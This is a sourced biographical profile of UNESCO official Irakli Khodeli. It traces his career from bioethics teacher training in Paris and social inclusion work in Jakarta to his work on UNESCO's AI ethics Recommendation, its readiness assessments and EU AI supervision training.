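# Irakli Khodeli: a career at UNESCO from bioethics to the ethics of AI

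## Who Irakli Khodeli is and what his employer does

Irakli Khodeli is an international civil servant at UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. He joined the organisation in 2006 and worked on bioethics and social policy before moving to artificial intelligence. By early 2024 he headed the unit that helps governments apply the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, the non-binding global standard that UNESCO's member states adopted in November 2021. Officials at his level are rarely profiled, so most readers will come across his name on a conference programme, in a news report about a country's AI policy, or as the contact person in a UNESCO project description.

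The fullest account of his career is *Irakli Khodeli*, a three-paragraph speaker biography from MWC Barcelona. The table below takes its outline from that biography and adds dates from other documents.

| Dates | Post | Place |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 to 2014 or 2015 | Staff member working on bioethics and the ethics of science and technology (in the team by 2012 at the latest) | Paris headquarters |
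| 2014 or 2015 to 2020 | Head of the Social and Human Sciences Unit | Jakarta |
| From 2020 | Work on the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | Paris headquarters |
| By February 2024, still in June 2025 | Head of the Ethics of AI Unit | Paris headquarters |

Some of these dates are less certain than they look in a table. He joined UNESCO in 2006 and probably joined the Paris bioethics team that same year, but the biography does not date that post separately. *The UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a web page for a 2023 panel from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, gives 2014 rather than 2015 as the start of his time in Jakarta. The earliest source to call him head of the unit is UN News' *How to develop ‘ethical AI’ and avoid potential dangers* (2024), and the latest is a newspaper report, *RI on course for ethical AI despite capacity gaps, UNESCO says*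 (Tasyarani, 2025). No 2026 source naming him has been found, so it is an assumption that he still holds the job.

Khodeli's biographies begin with his work at UNESCO, and searches in English and Georgian found nothing reliable about his education or any work before 2006. He is a different person from Irakli Beridze, who heads the AI and robotics centre of UNICRI, the UN's institute for research on crime and justice, according to Global Initiative's *Irakli Beridze*. Beridze shared a panel with a member of UNESCO's Ethics of AI unit at the event described in PMCG's *Advancing Ethical AI Readiness in Georgia*.

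### The Social and Human Sciences Sector

PreventionWeb's *United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Office* lists UNESCO's five fields of work: education, culture, natural sciences, communication and information, and social and human sciences. All of Khodeli's documented posts belong to the last of these. The secretariat's Social and Human Sciences Sector (SHS) handles the ethics of science, human rights, social inclusion and, more recently, the ethics of AI.

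An Assistant Director-General runs the sector, which is divided into divisions and then sections. UNESCO's job advertisement *Director for Research, Ethics and Inclusion (Social and Human Sciences)* describes a division with one section for bioethics and the ethics of science and technology, another for inclusion, rights and intercultural dialogue, and a third for youth. One person can hold posts at two levels at once. The Global Disability Fund's *Dafna Feinholz* lists Feinholz as both chief of the bioethics section and acting director of the division above it.

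Khodeli's career is easier to understand knowing that UNESCO's AI work grew out of its bioethics section. UNESCO's *Programme Specialist (Social and Human Sciences)*, a 2022 advertisement for a Paris post implementing and monitoring the Recommendation, had the new recruit reporting to the chief of bioethics. Someone at UNESCO could therefore move from bioethics to AI and keep the same chief. It is unclear how the Ethics of AI Unit relates to that section, and names in the sector change over time. An older course description, UNESCO's *Ethics Teacher Training Course (ETTC)*, lists Khodeli in a "Bioethics Team" within a "Division of Ethics and Global Change".

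The sector's ethics staff support the drafting of new standards and serve the expert committees that advise UNESCO. They also maintain the Global Ethics Observatory, a free database of ethics institutions, experts, legislation and teaching programmes, and help countries with national bioethics committees and ethics education, according to UNESCO's description of the programme. The work on national committees and education is part of what UNESCO calls capacity-building, which means the training, tools and advice that help a country put an agreed text into practice.

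Jups Kluyskens, an external consultant who evaluated the bioethics and science ethics programme for UNESCO, found that standard-setting still drove the work. The capacity-building was relevant, but it needed to respond more to what countries asked for and to use different methods of delivery. Kluyskens also thought that UNESCO made too little use of its partnerships. These findings concern the whole programme, so it would be unfair to blame one staff member for its weaknesses or to credit one with its successes.

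Outside Paris, the sector works through field offices. The Jakarta office represents UNESCO in all five fields in Brunei Darussalam, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and Timor-Leste, and is also the regional bureau for science for all of Asia and the Pacific. Khodeli's biography places his unit in the "Regional Science Bureau" but lists only those five countries, so he was probably responsible for them rather than the whole region.

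### Conventions, declarations and recommendations

UNESCO's member states set standards through texts it calls normative instruments. Whether these are binding depends on their type. A convention is a treaty that legally binds only the governments that ratify it. Some conventions also have permanent institutions. UNESCO's 2005 convention on the diversity of cultural expressions, for example, has its own governing bodies and statutory meetings, and IFACCA's *Programme Specialist, Culture* (2010) advertises a post serving them.

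Declarations and recommendations are not treaties, so states do not ratify them and break no treaty by failing to follow them. A declaration sets out shared principles, while a recommendation usually goes further into what governments should do in their own law and policy. The member states adopt the text together, and each then decides what to do about it. Article 23 of the Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights, the 2005 text behind much of Khodeli's early work, is worded accordingly: "States should endeavor to foster bioethics education and training at all levels".

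Such texts can still have an effect. Later instruments build on earlier ones. The preamble of UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, for example, cites a 2017 declaration on climate ethics and a 2017 recommendation on scientific researchers. Governments may also commit themselves voluntarily. Several have taken up the Recommendation's principles, and countries in Latin America and the Caribbean expressly aligned themselves with them in their Santiago Declaration, according to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026). But a text that no court will enforce needs somebody to promote it and help ministries work out what they need to do under it. Before the vote, UNESCO wrote in *JPO in Bioethics, Ethics of Science and Technology*, the terms of reference for a junior post, that the Recommendation would need "strong policy and capacity building support" to be effective.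 Khodeli's unit exists to provide that support.

### Member states, experts and staff

News reports tend to use "UNESCO" for three groups with quite different powers, all of which had a part in making the recommendation on the ethics of AI. The General Conference, in which the member states sit, decided at its fortieth session that there should be a recommendation. The Director-General, who leads the secretariat, set up an expert group in March 2020. The group worked online because of the pandemic, from the end of March to early May, and produced UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020). A committee of technical and legal experts designated by the member states later revised and approved the draft. The General Conference adopted it unanimously in November 2021, as Kaushik (2022) recounts in *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*.

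That expert group existed for a single text, but UNESCO also has permanent advisory bodies. One is the International Bioethics Committee, which was created in 1993 and has 36 independent experts appointed by the Director-General, according to a UNESCO brochure. The members cannot vote on what UNESCO adopts, but their advice can lead to work for the staff. In 2003 another of these bodies, the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology, recommended that UNESCO develop ethics courses. The secretariat later ran a course for ethics teachers, and Khodeli handled enquiries about it.

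Khodeli belongs to the secretariat, the permanent staff who prepare meetings, manage drafts and carry out the programme once governments have agreed on it. His biography accurately describes this supporting role, stating that he returned to Paris in 2020 "to support the elaboration, adoption and implementation" of the Recommendation. Anyone who introduces him as an author of the Recommendation, or as the person who got it adopted, is claiming more than his biography does.

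### "Programme specialist" and "head of unit"

Many UNESCO officials in this line of work are programme specialists, professional staff who design and run programmes. In 2022 UNESCO advertised for a *Programme Specialist (Social and Human Sciences)* in Jakarta at grade P-3, a middle rank on the UN's professional scale. Under the director of the Jakarta office, the holder would plan and carry out projects in the countries the office covers, advise governments and civil society, raise money, write reports and "supervise staff if needed". Candidates needed a master's degree or its equivalent and at least four years of relevant experience, though a first degree with two further years might be accepted instead.

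This advertisement gives a fair idea of the kind of work Khodeli did in Jakarta. But UNESCO published it about two years after he left, and nothing shows that he held that post or grade. We also can't infer his education from its degree requirement.

A head of unit is responsible for a team and its work, a function an official can have alongside a job title. For example, UNESCO's *National Programme Officer (Social and Human Sciences)*, a notice from the New Delhi office, places the new recruit under one person who is "Programme Specialist and Chief" of social and human sciences. So if one event programme lists Khodeli as a programme specialist and another as head of a unit, the difference doesn't necessarily mean that he was promoted or that either organiser made a mistake.

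A programme specialist at UNESCO does not necessarily head a unit. PMCG's account of the event in Georgia lists Adrian James Wright as a programme specialist in the Ethics of AI unit, and UNESCO's *Programme Specialist* advertises a post managing a single project in four countries with money from the McGovern Foundation. Khodeli's speaker biographies mention what he leads but omit his job title and grade.

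### What the sources can prove

No independent profile of Khodeli has been found. The available sources are scattered short texts, most of them written for purposes other than profiling him.

Most of this account comes from speaker biographies, and fewer of them are independent than it seems. The biography on the MWC Barcelona site is identical to the one on *Irakli Khodeli*, a conference page for a panel on privacy and neuroscience on 13 May 2025. Most likely he or UNESCO supplied the text to both organisers, in which case the two pages count as one source. The ITU biography is worded differently and agrees on the broad sequence from Jakarta to Paris, which helps, although it probably also comes from him or his office. Such biographies are good evidence of what posts he held and where, but poor evidence of how well he did the work. The statement that he "led the development of capacity-building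 initiatives", for example, is an employee's or employer's description, and it doesn't name any initiative that an outsider could check.

Khodeli's slides for a forum of Southeast Asian officials on 30 October 2015 (Khodeli, 2015, in *Promoting Social Inclusion Through Innovation*) carry his name and that of UNESCO's Jakarta office, so he was working there by that date. They don't show whether he had arrived that year or the year before. They also mention UNESCO projects in Malaysia and Timor-Leste, but don't indicate what he did on them.

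Of these sources, contact lines are the easiest to read too much into. In 2012 WAFML carried a call for applicants to a training course in Baku. Applicants were to send their forms to Khodeli at UNESCO's Bioethics Section, so he worked there that summer, but the teachers were three other people. ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2024* (2024) lists him as the contact for two AI projects. One concerns the supervision of AI in the European Union, with the EU and the Dutch Digital Infrastructure Authority as partners. The other, with the Japanese government, is for Africa and small island states. He may have run both projects, or he may only have been their contact. A contact line shows only that he had some responsibility for answering questions about a project.

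Press quotations are better evidence of his title and his words on a given date. UN News is the UN's own news service, so its interview is hardly an independent check. Tasyarani, writing for The Jakarta Post, an independent newspaper, quotes him as saying that the Indonesian authorities "have been very serious in their engagement with UNESCO". He was speaking for UNESCO about a government it works with, so the remark is evidence more of UNESCO's public position than of his private judgement.

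## Bioethics in Paris and social sciences in Jakarta, 2006 to 2020

Khodeli joined UNESCO in 2006, the year after its General Conference adopted the Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights by acclamation on 19 October 2005. The declaration covers matters such as patients' consent, respect for individual autonomy and society's responsibility for health. The bioethics team in Paris had the job of getting countries to use it. UNESCO's description of the Ethics Teacher Training Course is one of the few documents from those years that mention Khodeli by name. It defines the job as promoting, spreading and elaborating the declaration's principles "for practical purposes".

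UNESCO set up two programmes between 2004 and 2006. One helped governments create national bioethics committees, and the other supported the teaching of ethics at universities. Most of Khodeli's links to the Paris team concern the teaching programme.

### Committees and classrooms

Article 19 of the Declaration calls for "independent, multidisciplinary and pluralist ethics committees". A national committee of this kind advises the government on ethical questions in medicine and science and encourages public debate about them. According to Jups Kluyskens's evaluation of the bioethics programme (UNESCO, 2017), staff began their help by visiting a country to find out what experts, university teaching, laws and review procedures it already had. They then brought the interested parties together to agree on a plan.

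Three years of support began once the government had founded its committee. In the first year, the members and their secretariat learned working methods and built up a stock of documents. The second year covered bioethics, including research ethics, and making contact with experienced committees abroad. The third covered specialised topics that mattered locally. Three international experts, most of them past or present members of UNESCO's advisory bodies, gave the training unpaid.

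Only a government can set up a national committee, and the government often has to fund it too. When members of such committees met in Mexico City in November 2009, several asked whether a committee funded by a ministry can be independent of that ministry. According to UNESCO's conference report, they largely agreed that a committee earns its independence through the quality of its work and the integrity of its members, regardless of who funds it. Founding the committee by law also helps. Some participants said that non-democratic countries pose different problems, which the report does not resolve.

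The education programme, which responded to Article 23, had three parts. The Bioethics Core Curriculum, whose syllabus UNESCO published in 2008, is a basic set of teaching materials that universities can adapt to local conditions. The Ethics Teacher Training Course prepared people to teach such material. UNESCO Chairs are university programmes that carry UNESCO's name, but the universities pay for them. Kluyskens estimated that 31 universities introduced the curriculum between 2010 and 2016. The people she surveyed thought the curriculum was the most effective part of the programme, partly because it needed little support from UNESCO.

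### The Ethics Teacher Training Course

The course was based on the idea that good materials are of limited use if the teacher doesn't know how to teach them. UNESCO's description of the course is undated, but the list of past courses ends in 2011, so the description was probably written that year or soon after.

A course lasted five days and took 20 to 30 participants. Four experts usually taught it, one of whom might come from the host institution. Applicants needed a master's degree in a field such as law, medicine or philosophy, a university position that allowed them to teach, and good English. They also had to write a two-page letter explaining why they wanted to attend and how they expected to use what they learned. UNESCO preferred candidates between 30 and 45 because it wanted younger teachers who would expand ethics teaching in their own countries.

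Participants had reading to do before they arrived, including the Declaration, the core curriculum and a text on classroom communication. Each also prepared a 15-minute lesson on an ethical topic of their choice and taught it to the other participants and the experts. The experts then commented on it. With 30 participants, the lessons take seven and a half hours before any feedback, which largely explains why the classes were small.

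The first course on the list took place in Bucharest in 2006. Three followed in 2007, at Egerton University in Kenya, in Bratislava and in Riyadh. Later courses were in Minsk in 2008, Dubrovnik in 2010 and 2011, and Belgrade in 2011. Tuition was free, but participants paid for their own travel, food and lodging. In Dubrovnik the host charged 40 euros and offered scholarships to people from 14 countries in south-eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, including Georgia.

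Khodeli's name comes at the end of the description, as the person to contact for more information. He is not among the eight experts UNESCO lists as teachers of the course. He is also unlikely to have created the course, as it was first held in the year he joined. He probably dealt with enquiries, as he did for the training course in Baku in 2012. He may well have done more, such as choosing participants or negotiating with host universities, but no known document shows it.

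### A file from Mexico City

UNESCO organised the Mexico City meeting with money from the European Commission, and more than 100 people from national bioethics bodies and international organisations attended. The text of UNESCO's conference report does not mention Khodeli, but the stored PDF contains annotations by a user called "i_khodeli", who typed "Annex II" on the cover of a magazine attached to the report. Khodeli therefore very likely helped to put the file together, but this doesn't show that he organised the conference, wrote the report or was even in Mexico.

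The annexes, which reproduce articles from *SHS Views*, the magazine of the Social and Human Sciences Sector, point to two of his colleagues instead. The first article, on the postponement of the conference from May 2009 because of the swine flu outbreak, gives Sabina Colombo as the contact. For the new dates in November, the contact is Gisselle Burbano Fuertes. The last article, on the conference itself, gives only a web address. Burbano Fuertes had the same telephone number in 2009 as Khodeli has in the later course description, so perhaps they shared an office or he took over some of her work.

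Khodeli is one of 41 contributors listed in the January to March 2010 issue of the sector's magazine, which covered the conference. The article on the conference is unsigned and could be by any of them. The list shows that he was contributing to the magazine about two years before the call for applicants to the Baku course. Together with the annotations, it makes it likely that he was already working with the bioethics team by early 2010.

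### Did the training work?

Kluyskens's evaluation covers 2010 to 2016, which includes Khodeli's last years in Paris and his first in Jakarta. She read UNESCO's documents, interviewed 27 people and ran four surveys. She estimated that UNESCO held 30 teacher training courses in that period, with 560 graduates from 60 countries. In an annex to UNESCO's evaluation, the bioethics section itself reported at least 18 regional courses with an average of 20 participants, or about 360 people. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because the lower one is a minimum and may leave out some courses. The need for an estimate suggests, however, that UNESCO didn't keep good records of the courses.

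It is even less clear what the graduates did afterwards, because UNESCO had no systematic way of finding out whether they used what they had learned. Kluyskens heard of some who did, but she called this evidence anecdotal, and the section acknowledged that it had no data on the impact of its programmes. Her survey reached 320 people who had taken part in either programme, but only 76 replied, and those who had found the training useful may have been more likely to answer. Roughly 560 people completed a course, but it is unknown whether ethics teaching improved as a result.

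Kluyskens thought UNESCO should keep the course, but she objected to how it was delivered. Few other organisations offered anything like it, and many more people wanted to attend than UNESCO could take. Teaching in person took a great deal of field staff's time, and the budget did not allow for more courses. She recommended looking at other methods, including online teaching. Most of the trainers also came from Western universities, with few from Africa, and there was little money for the follow-up courses that former participants asked for. UNESCO had set up an online platform for former participants, which 98 people had joined, but the sector's management conceded that it was not very active.

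The committees programme's three years were too long because members of national committees changed often and took their training with them. UNESCO rarely had the resources to help the committees afterwards. Latin America was an exception, and respondents also thought the programme had been most successful there. They credited the specialist in Montevideo, who had a background in bioethics and worked only on that subject.

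Even the number of committees is uncertain. One passage of the evaluation, based on a UNESCO brochure, reports 19 new committees in 2015 alone. The section's own figures are eight new committees from 2010 to 2016, a total of 14, and five more in preparation. The last two figures add up to 19, so the brochure may have given a running total that the evaluation reports as the number for one year. Kluyskens wrote that the exact number was hard to determine.

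Funding explains some of this. UNESCO's budget fell by about 35% in 2012, after a financial crisis in 2011. Spending on bioethics activities, excluding salaries, dropped from $1.33 million in 2010–2011 to $275,000 in 2012–2013, then recovered to $1.24 million in 2014–2015. If Khodeli was still handling the teacher training course in 2012 and 2013, as seems likely, he had very little to spend.

Kluyskens also interviewed him. He is one of 14 UNESCO staff on the list of interviewees, where his entry reads "Programme Specialist - UNESCO Office in Jakarta". She attributes none of the evaluation's findings to him, so we can't tell what he told her or whether he shared her criticisms.

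### The move to Jakarta

ITU's biography of Khodeli gives 2014 as the year he moved to Jakarta, while MWC Barcelona's gives 2015. No known document settles which is correct. The gap may be small, for example if he was appointed in one year and arrived in the next.

Khodeli moved from headquarters to the field at the same time as the bioethics work he had been involved in. In 2014 UNESCO began to shift money and responsibilities from Paris to its field offices, with 2014 and 2015 as a transition period. As part of this change, field staff became responsible for running the committees programme and the teacher training course in their regions. Nothing shows that the reform was the reason for Khodeli's move, but it meant he could continue working on bioethics in the field.

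Bioethics could only be part of the job, though. The staffing table in UNESCO's evaluation lists 12 people covering bioethics in 12 field offices in 2017, which suggests there was one in Jakarta. All except the specialist in Montevideo also worked on other subjects, such as youth policy and intercultural dialogue. The table puts the posts in Bangkok, Beijing and Jakarta at grade P-4 or P-3. Khodeli's title in the list of interviewees suggests that he was the person counted for Jakarta. If so, this grade range is the best available indication of his rank, and the table also suggests that the unit he headed was small.

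Kluyskens found tension between the field offices and Paris. Some field staff felt headquarters was micromanaging them. The bioethics section replied that most field staff had no background in the subject and needed strong support. This probably applied less to Khodeli than to most of his colleagues in the field, because he had worked in the Paris team.

The unit dealt with the five countries that the Jakarta office covers, and according to Development Asia it still did so under a later head, Undral Ganbaatar. Khodeli's own biography lists his subjects as social inclusion, human rights, bioethics and sustainability science, all in connection with the Sustainable Development Goals, the targets that UN member states set themselves for 2030. There are slides from his work on inclusion and a newspaper report on his human rights work, but his work on bioethics and sustainability science in Jakarta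 is hardly documented.

### Inclusion, innovation and sustainability science

Khodeli opened his October 2015 talk to Southeast Asian officials with a joke about definitions, citing the jazz pianist Thelonious Monk's remark that you are supposed to know jazz when you hear it. He then used the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs' definition of social inclusion as lowering the economic, social and cultural barriers that keep people from taking full part in society. He went on to ask what the goal of "inclusive societies" means in practice and which policies are likely to work.

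UNESCO responded with a project that used social science methods to help officials measure how inclusive a policy was and then improve it. The project dealt with Malaysia's national policy on science, technology and innovation and Timor-Leste's policy on people with disabilities. It also included consultations in Cambodia, which is not one of the five countries in Khodeli's biography. He called the project "pioneering", but the slides contain no results, and it was probably too early for any.

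One slide on why reforms fail lists five ingredients of change and the result when each is missing. According to the slide, a lack of vision leads to confusion, a lack of capacity to anxiety, a lack of incentives to resistance, a lack of resources to frustration, and the lack of an action plan to false starts. The slide includes no evidence for these pairings, so it is better read as a checklist for officials than as a finding.

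Most of the talk was about Malaysia and "inclusive innovation", meaning new products and services that poor or excluded people can afford. Khodeli set out five tests for it:

- The price has to be low enough for the people concerned.
- The innovation has to last without depending on government subsidies.
- The quality has to be good.
- It has to reach excluded groups, such as the poor, women and girls, or people with disabilities.
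- It has to reach a large number of them.

The second test is the most debatable. Some of the people he wanted to reach may be too poor for any company to serve at a profit, and he offered no answer to that in his slides. He did see a role for the state in other ways. His suggestions included incentives for private companies, a duty for public research bodies to work on inclusive innovation, support for grassroots inventors and independent monitoring of the results. He ended with UNESCO's Inclusive Policy Lab, an online service where officials were to find examples of policies, work on new ones together and get training.

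In sustainability science, researchers from different disciplines work together on global challenges. UNESCO began an international project on it in October 2015 with support from Japan's education and science ministry. The project held three symposia, and its main product was the *Guidelines on Sustainability Science in Research and Education*. The Jakarta bureau took part, alongside three of UNESCO's sectors, including Khodeli's. His biography probably refers to this work, but UNESCO's summary of the project does not name him.

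The evidence on bioethics in the region is limited to one detail. According to Kluyskens, Malaysia's national committee was one of four that met UNESCO's target of 30% women among active members. She did not credit anyone in particular with this.

### The agreement with Indonesia's human rights commission

On 26 April 2017 UNESCO and Komnas HAM, Indonesia's national human rights commission, signed a memorandum of understanding on the links between human rights and the Sustainable Development Goals, according to *Komnas HAM, UNESCO strengthen cooperation* (Sapiie, 2017). They agreed that human rights would guide the work on the goals, and that the goals would give governments a practical way to realise those rights, with measurable results.

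Roichatul Aswidah, representing the commission's chairman, went further, saying that Indonesia could achieve the goals only by building human rights, above all equality and non-discrimination, into its national development planning. Khodeli, introduced as UNESCO Jakarta's head of social and human science, was more diplomatic. He said that Indonesia's priorities, such as reducing poverty and inequality, building strong institutions and acting on climate change, were directly relevant to its human rights obligations. He added that the world of 2030 would have nine billion people and growing pressure on resources, and that it had to meet these challenges by "putting human rights front and center".

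The remark is one of the few from his Jakarta years that an independent newspaper recorded. It states UNESCO's position in general terms, as one would expect at a signing ceremony. Sapiie does not report who negotiated the memorandum or who signed it for UNESCO. The article appeared on the day of the signing, too early to show whether the memorandum led to anything.

### Back to teacher training in Tbilisi

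In November 2019 UNESCO held the Ethics Teacher Training Course in Georgia for the first time, together with Ilia State University in Tbilisi. UNESCO's announcement lists Khodeli as the contact, with the title of programme specialist for social and human sciences, but does not give his office. According to both biographies he was still posted to Jakarta, and his unit there did not cover Georgia. He may have kept some responsibility for the course from his time in Paris, or colleagues may have asked him because he knew it well.

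The format had hardly changed since the description of about 2011. The course still lasted five days and took at most 30 people, each of whom taught a 15-minute lesson and received comments on it. Tuition was free, and participants still had to pay for travel and accommodation, though UNESCO now offered to help them find outside funding. The Tbilisi course still relied on a week of in-person teaching, two years after Kluyskens had recommended new ways of delivering the course and four years after UNESCO had begun its own review of the method.

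A Dublin City University news item, *DCU Institute of Ethics' Bert Gordijn teaches aspiring ethics teachers at UNESCO Ethics Teacher Training Course*, confirms that the course took place. Gordijn, who directed the institute, was already on UNESCO's list of teachers when Khodeli was answering enquiries in Paris. Neither document records how many people attended or whether Khodeli travelled to Tbilisi himself. He returned to headquarters the following year.

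## Work on the ethics of AI, from 2020 to the present

Khodeli returned to Paris in 2020, the year UNESCO began drafting its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. His biographies don't give a month, so he may have arrived before or after the expert group finished its first draft that May. The draft, in UNESCO's *Outcome document* (2020), has a reference number beginning "SHS/BIO", which suggests that his former bioethics colleagues were handling the AI text from the start.

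### The Recommendation

UNESCO held regional consultations on a draft of its *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021), which the General Conference then adopted at its session of 9 to 24 November 2021. IRCAI, an AI research centre linked to UNESCO, says in *AI and Ethics* that it hosted one of the consultations, wrote the report on it and helped to combine the feedback from the others.

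Secretariat staff can influence a text like the Recommendation while managing its drafts, because they sort, group and summarise the comments received. No known document credits Khodeli with a passage of the Recommendation or describes his work on it before the vote.

More is known about Khodeli's work after the Recommendation. Paragraph 49 commits UNESCO to developing a "readiness assessment methodology" for interested governments, and Khodeli has publicly explained this method and discussed its results.

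### A gradual move to AI

AI was only part of his job at first. His biography in ITU's *WSIS Action Lines C10*, a page for a 2023 panel, describes him as promoting ethical reflection on new technologies, including AI, connected devices, neurotechnology (devices that record or alter brain activity) and climate engineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate). He was also coordinating work on two normative instruments, the 2005 bioethics declaration and the Recommendation, by designing and delivering capacity-building programmes.

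Khodeli still dealt with the other subjects after he became head of the Ethics of AI Unit. He was due to join a conference panel in May 2025 on the privacy of brain data. His background in bioethics made him a natural choice, because consent and privacy are central to both fields.

### How a country assesses its readiness

The Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM) is a long questionnaire about a country's laws, institutions and resources. UNESCO launched it in Prague on 13 December 2022, at the first Global Forum on the Ethics of AI, together with the Ethical Impact Assessment, a tool for examining particular AI systems. According to UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023), UNESCO staff did the initial research and wrote a rough draft. More than 20 outside experts then commented on the draft in five groups, one for each part of the questionnaire, and the staff revised it in response.

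Indonesia is the best example of an assessment followed from start to finish, because Khodeli spoke both at the launch and after the results came out. UNESCO's partner there was Kominfo, the communications ministry, which had issued a circular on AI ethics in 2023. The two began preparing in early 2024 with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, according to Green Network's *UNESCO dan Kominfo Luncurkan Alat Ukur Kesiapan Penerapan AI* (2024), and held the launch in Jakarta on 27 May.

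An independent consultant or research organisation carries out the assessment with help from a national team, whose members come from government, universities, civil society, companies and UNESCO's staff. The questionnaire begins with general questions, such as which ministries are responsible for AI and whether the government tells people when AI makes decisions about them in public services. The rest covers five dimensions. The table lists some of the subjects in each, with a finding from one country that UNESCO (2025) reported to a UN panel on science and technology.

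| Dimension | Some of the subjects covered | Example of a finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legal and regulatory | AI strategy, data protection, public procurement | Chile's ministries had trouble coordinating on data quality and sharing |
| Social and cultural | Equality, public trust, environment, health | Women made up fewer than 30% of science and technology students in Senegal |
| Scientific and educational | Research, AI talent, school curricula | 15% of South Africans had basic computer skills |
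| Economic | Labour markets, investment | Indonesia spent 0.2% of GDP on research and development |
| Technical and infrastructural | Internet access, computing power, statistics | 17% of people in rural Kenya were connected to the internet, against 44% in towns |

Many questions have follow-ups, because a country can have a policy that achieves nothing. If a country has an AI strategy, for example, the assessors ask whether it has a budget, a detailed plan and some form of monitoring. Khodeli gave data protection as another example at the Jakarta launch, according to Rumah Pemilu's *Unesco Launches Instrument for Assessment of a Country's AI Readiness*. The assessors ask whether there is a law, whether one is on the way if there isn't, and how well it protects people and gives them control over their data. He credited the tool to experts from various countries "who have assisted the UNESCO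 secretariat".

For the numerical questions, the team can mostly use public datasets. If a dataset leaves the country out, they may use local figures, even if these are not fully comparable with other countries' figures. They don't have to answer every question, but they must provide enough information to cover every category.

The questionnaire is only part of the process. According to UNESCO (2024), more than 500 people in five regions, from Aceh to Bali, took part in the Indonesian assessment. Rural participants were mainly concerned about jobs, while urban participants put more emphasis on responsible use. Few people knew that AI can reinforce bias and discrimination, which UNESCO considered a problem in a country with so many ethnic groups. AI research also had less funding than in neighbouring countries.

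The assessment ends with a country report and recommendations. In October 2024, UNESCO and the ministry announced that they had completed the assessment, the first in Southeast Asia, and invited selected groups to review the report. They advised Indonesia to create a national AI agency to coordinate policy and set standards. They also wanted researchers and start-ups outside the capital to have fair access to AI education and infrastructure. UNESCO published the report during the week of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, according to The Jakarta Post's *Are we ready for AI research in Indonesia* (2025). ANTARA's *Indonesia shares AI-RAM insights at UNESCO Global Forum* (2025) reported that Nezar Patria, Indonesia's deputy minister for digital affairs, presented the country's experience at UNESCO's forum in Bangkok that June.

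A completed assessment shows that a country has examined itself, but not that its government has changed anything. It is also a poor basis for ranking countries, because each is free to use local figures. UNESCO says that ranking is not the aim, although it would like countries to compare their findings on particular subjects.

### More than 70 countries

The latest count, from UNESCO's submission of November 2025, is more than 70 countries using the RAM, up from about 60 a year earlier. Both figures include countries that are still working on their assessments.

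Much of this depends on outside money. According to the same submission, projects funded by the McGovern Foundation cover 15 countries, those funded by Japan cover 24, and one funded by the European Commission covers 18, for a total of 57 if no country appears twice. This funding probably lets UNESCO offer the assessment to far more governments than its regular budget would allow, but the pace depends partly on what donors want to fund.

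Khodeli had some responsibility for this wider programme. ITU lists him as the contact for the Japanese-funded project, which used the RAM and ran from 2022 to 2024, and for AI Ethics Experts Without Borders, a network launched in February 2024. The network's members, including academics, consultants and civil servants, advise governments on request and use the RAM as one of their main tools.

### Supervising AI in Europe

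His unit's best-documented European project, Supervising AI by Competent Authorities, was set up to help public bodies enforce the EU's AI Act. Under the Act, these bodies, known as competent authorities, have a legal duty to check whether AI systems comply with the law. For many of them this was new work that required new skills. UNESCO, the European Commission and the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure (RDI) launched the project in The Hague on 5 October 2023.

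UNESCO was to do most of the work, according to the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure's *Designing Institutional Frameworks for the Ethical Governance of AI in the Netherlands* (2023). Its staff were to survey how countries in Europe and elsewhere supervised AI, write case studies, collect good practices and train officials. They would then set out ways the authorities could organise their work and help them act on the advice. The Dutch authority would put UNESCO in touch with its counterparts in other EU countries and comment on drafts. The European Commission supported the work through its Technical Support Instrument, which helps member states with reforms.

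This is almost certainly the project for which ITU lists Khodeli as the contact. ITU describes the same partners, the same three phases (a survey, training and consultations) and the same final year, 2025. Only the starting dates differ, as ITU gives 2024, while the European Commission's *Supervising Artificial Intelligence by Competent Authorities* dates UNESCO's support from December 2023 to December 2025. A launch event took place in The Hague in March 2024, so ITU's date may refer to when the work got going.

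By the Commission's count, more than 700 civil servants from over 15 EU countries attended training in person. Eight specialised modules drew more than 200 registrations. The case studies covered an algorithm that determines unemployment benefits, a chatbot system for public bodies and the AI Act's rules on labelling. UNESCO produced a map of the steps towards complying with the Act, a training toolkit and a board game called Red Flag Rising. The project also helped create a Global Network of AI Supervisory Authorities, which could outlast the funding.

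The Commission reports that 97% of respondents said the training met their needs, and that all of them thought the case-study exercises had improved their understanding, but it doesn't say how many people responded. The answers also don't measure whether the officials became better at supervising AI. Kluyskens had found much the same problem with UNESCO's courses for ethics teachers. The attendance figures are more useful, since they show that the project reached well beyond the Netherlands.

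UNESCO's *Capacity Building for Competent Authorities on AI* (2025), the programme of an expert roundtable at UNESCO's headquarters on 28 May 2025, lists Khodeli and a colleague, Angelica Fernandez, as chairs of the last half-hour. In that session, the experts were to discuss and confirm the day's main points for use in the project's final products. The speakers included officials from the Netherlands, Sweden and Brazil. They were to discuss how authorities of different sizes could organise themselves and how to use regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI systems under a regulator's supervision.

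The programme is better evidence than a contact line because it lists a specific, though modest, task for Khodeli in the project. However, it records what the organisers planned rather than what happened on the day. A later project report on training for supervisory authorities may well draw on the roundtable, but there is no evidence that Khodeli wrote it.

### What he has said about AI

Khodeli's few published remarks on AI are short and date from 2024 and 2025. He has probably said much more at conferences without transcripts.

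Khodeli made his most general statement in the interview with UN News after the Global Forum in Slovenia in February 2024. Aisén Etcheverry, Chile's science minister, had just raised the problem of people without access to digital tools. Khodeli replied that "the fruits of scientific progress" should be shared fairly among all peoples, and that this applied to AI because it held so much promise for development. He wanted countries of the global South to take part in discussions about governing AI, which should not be left to the places where the companies are based. He had raised a similar concern in his 2015 slides on inclusive innovation. He did not say in the interview who should pay for wider access or how much influence poorer countries should have.

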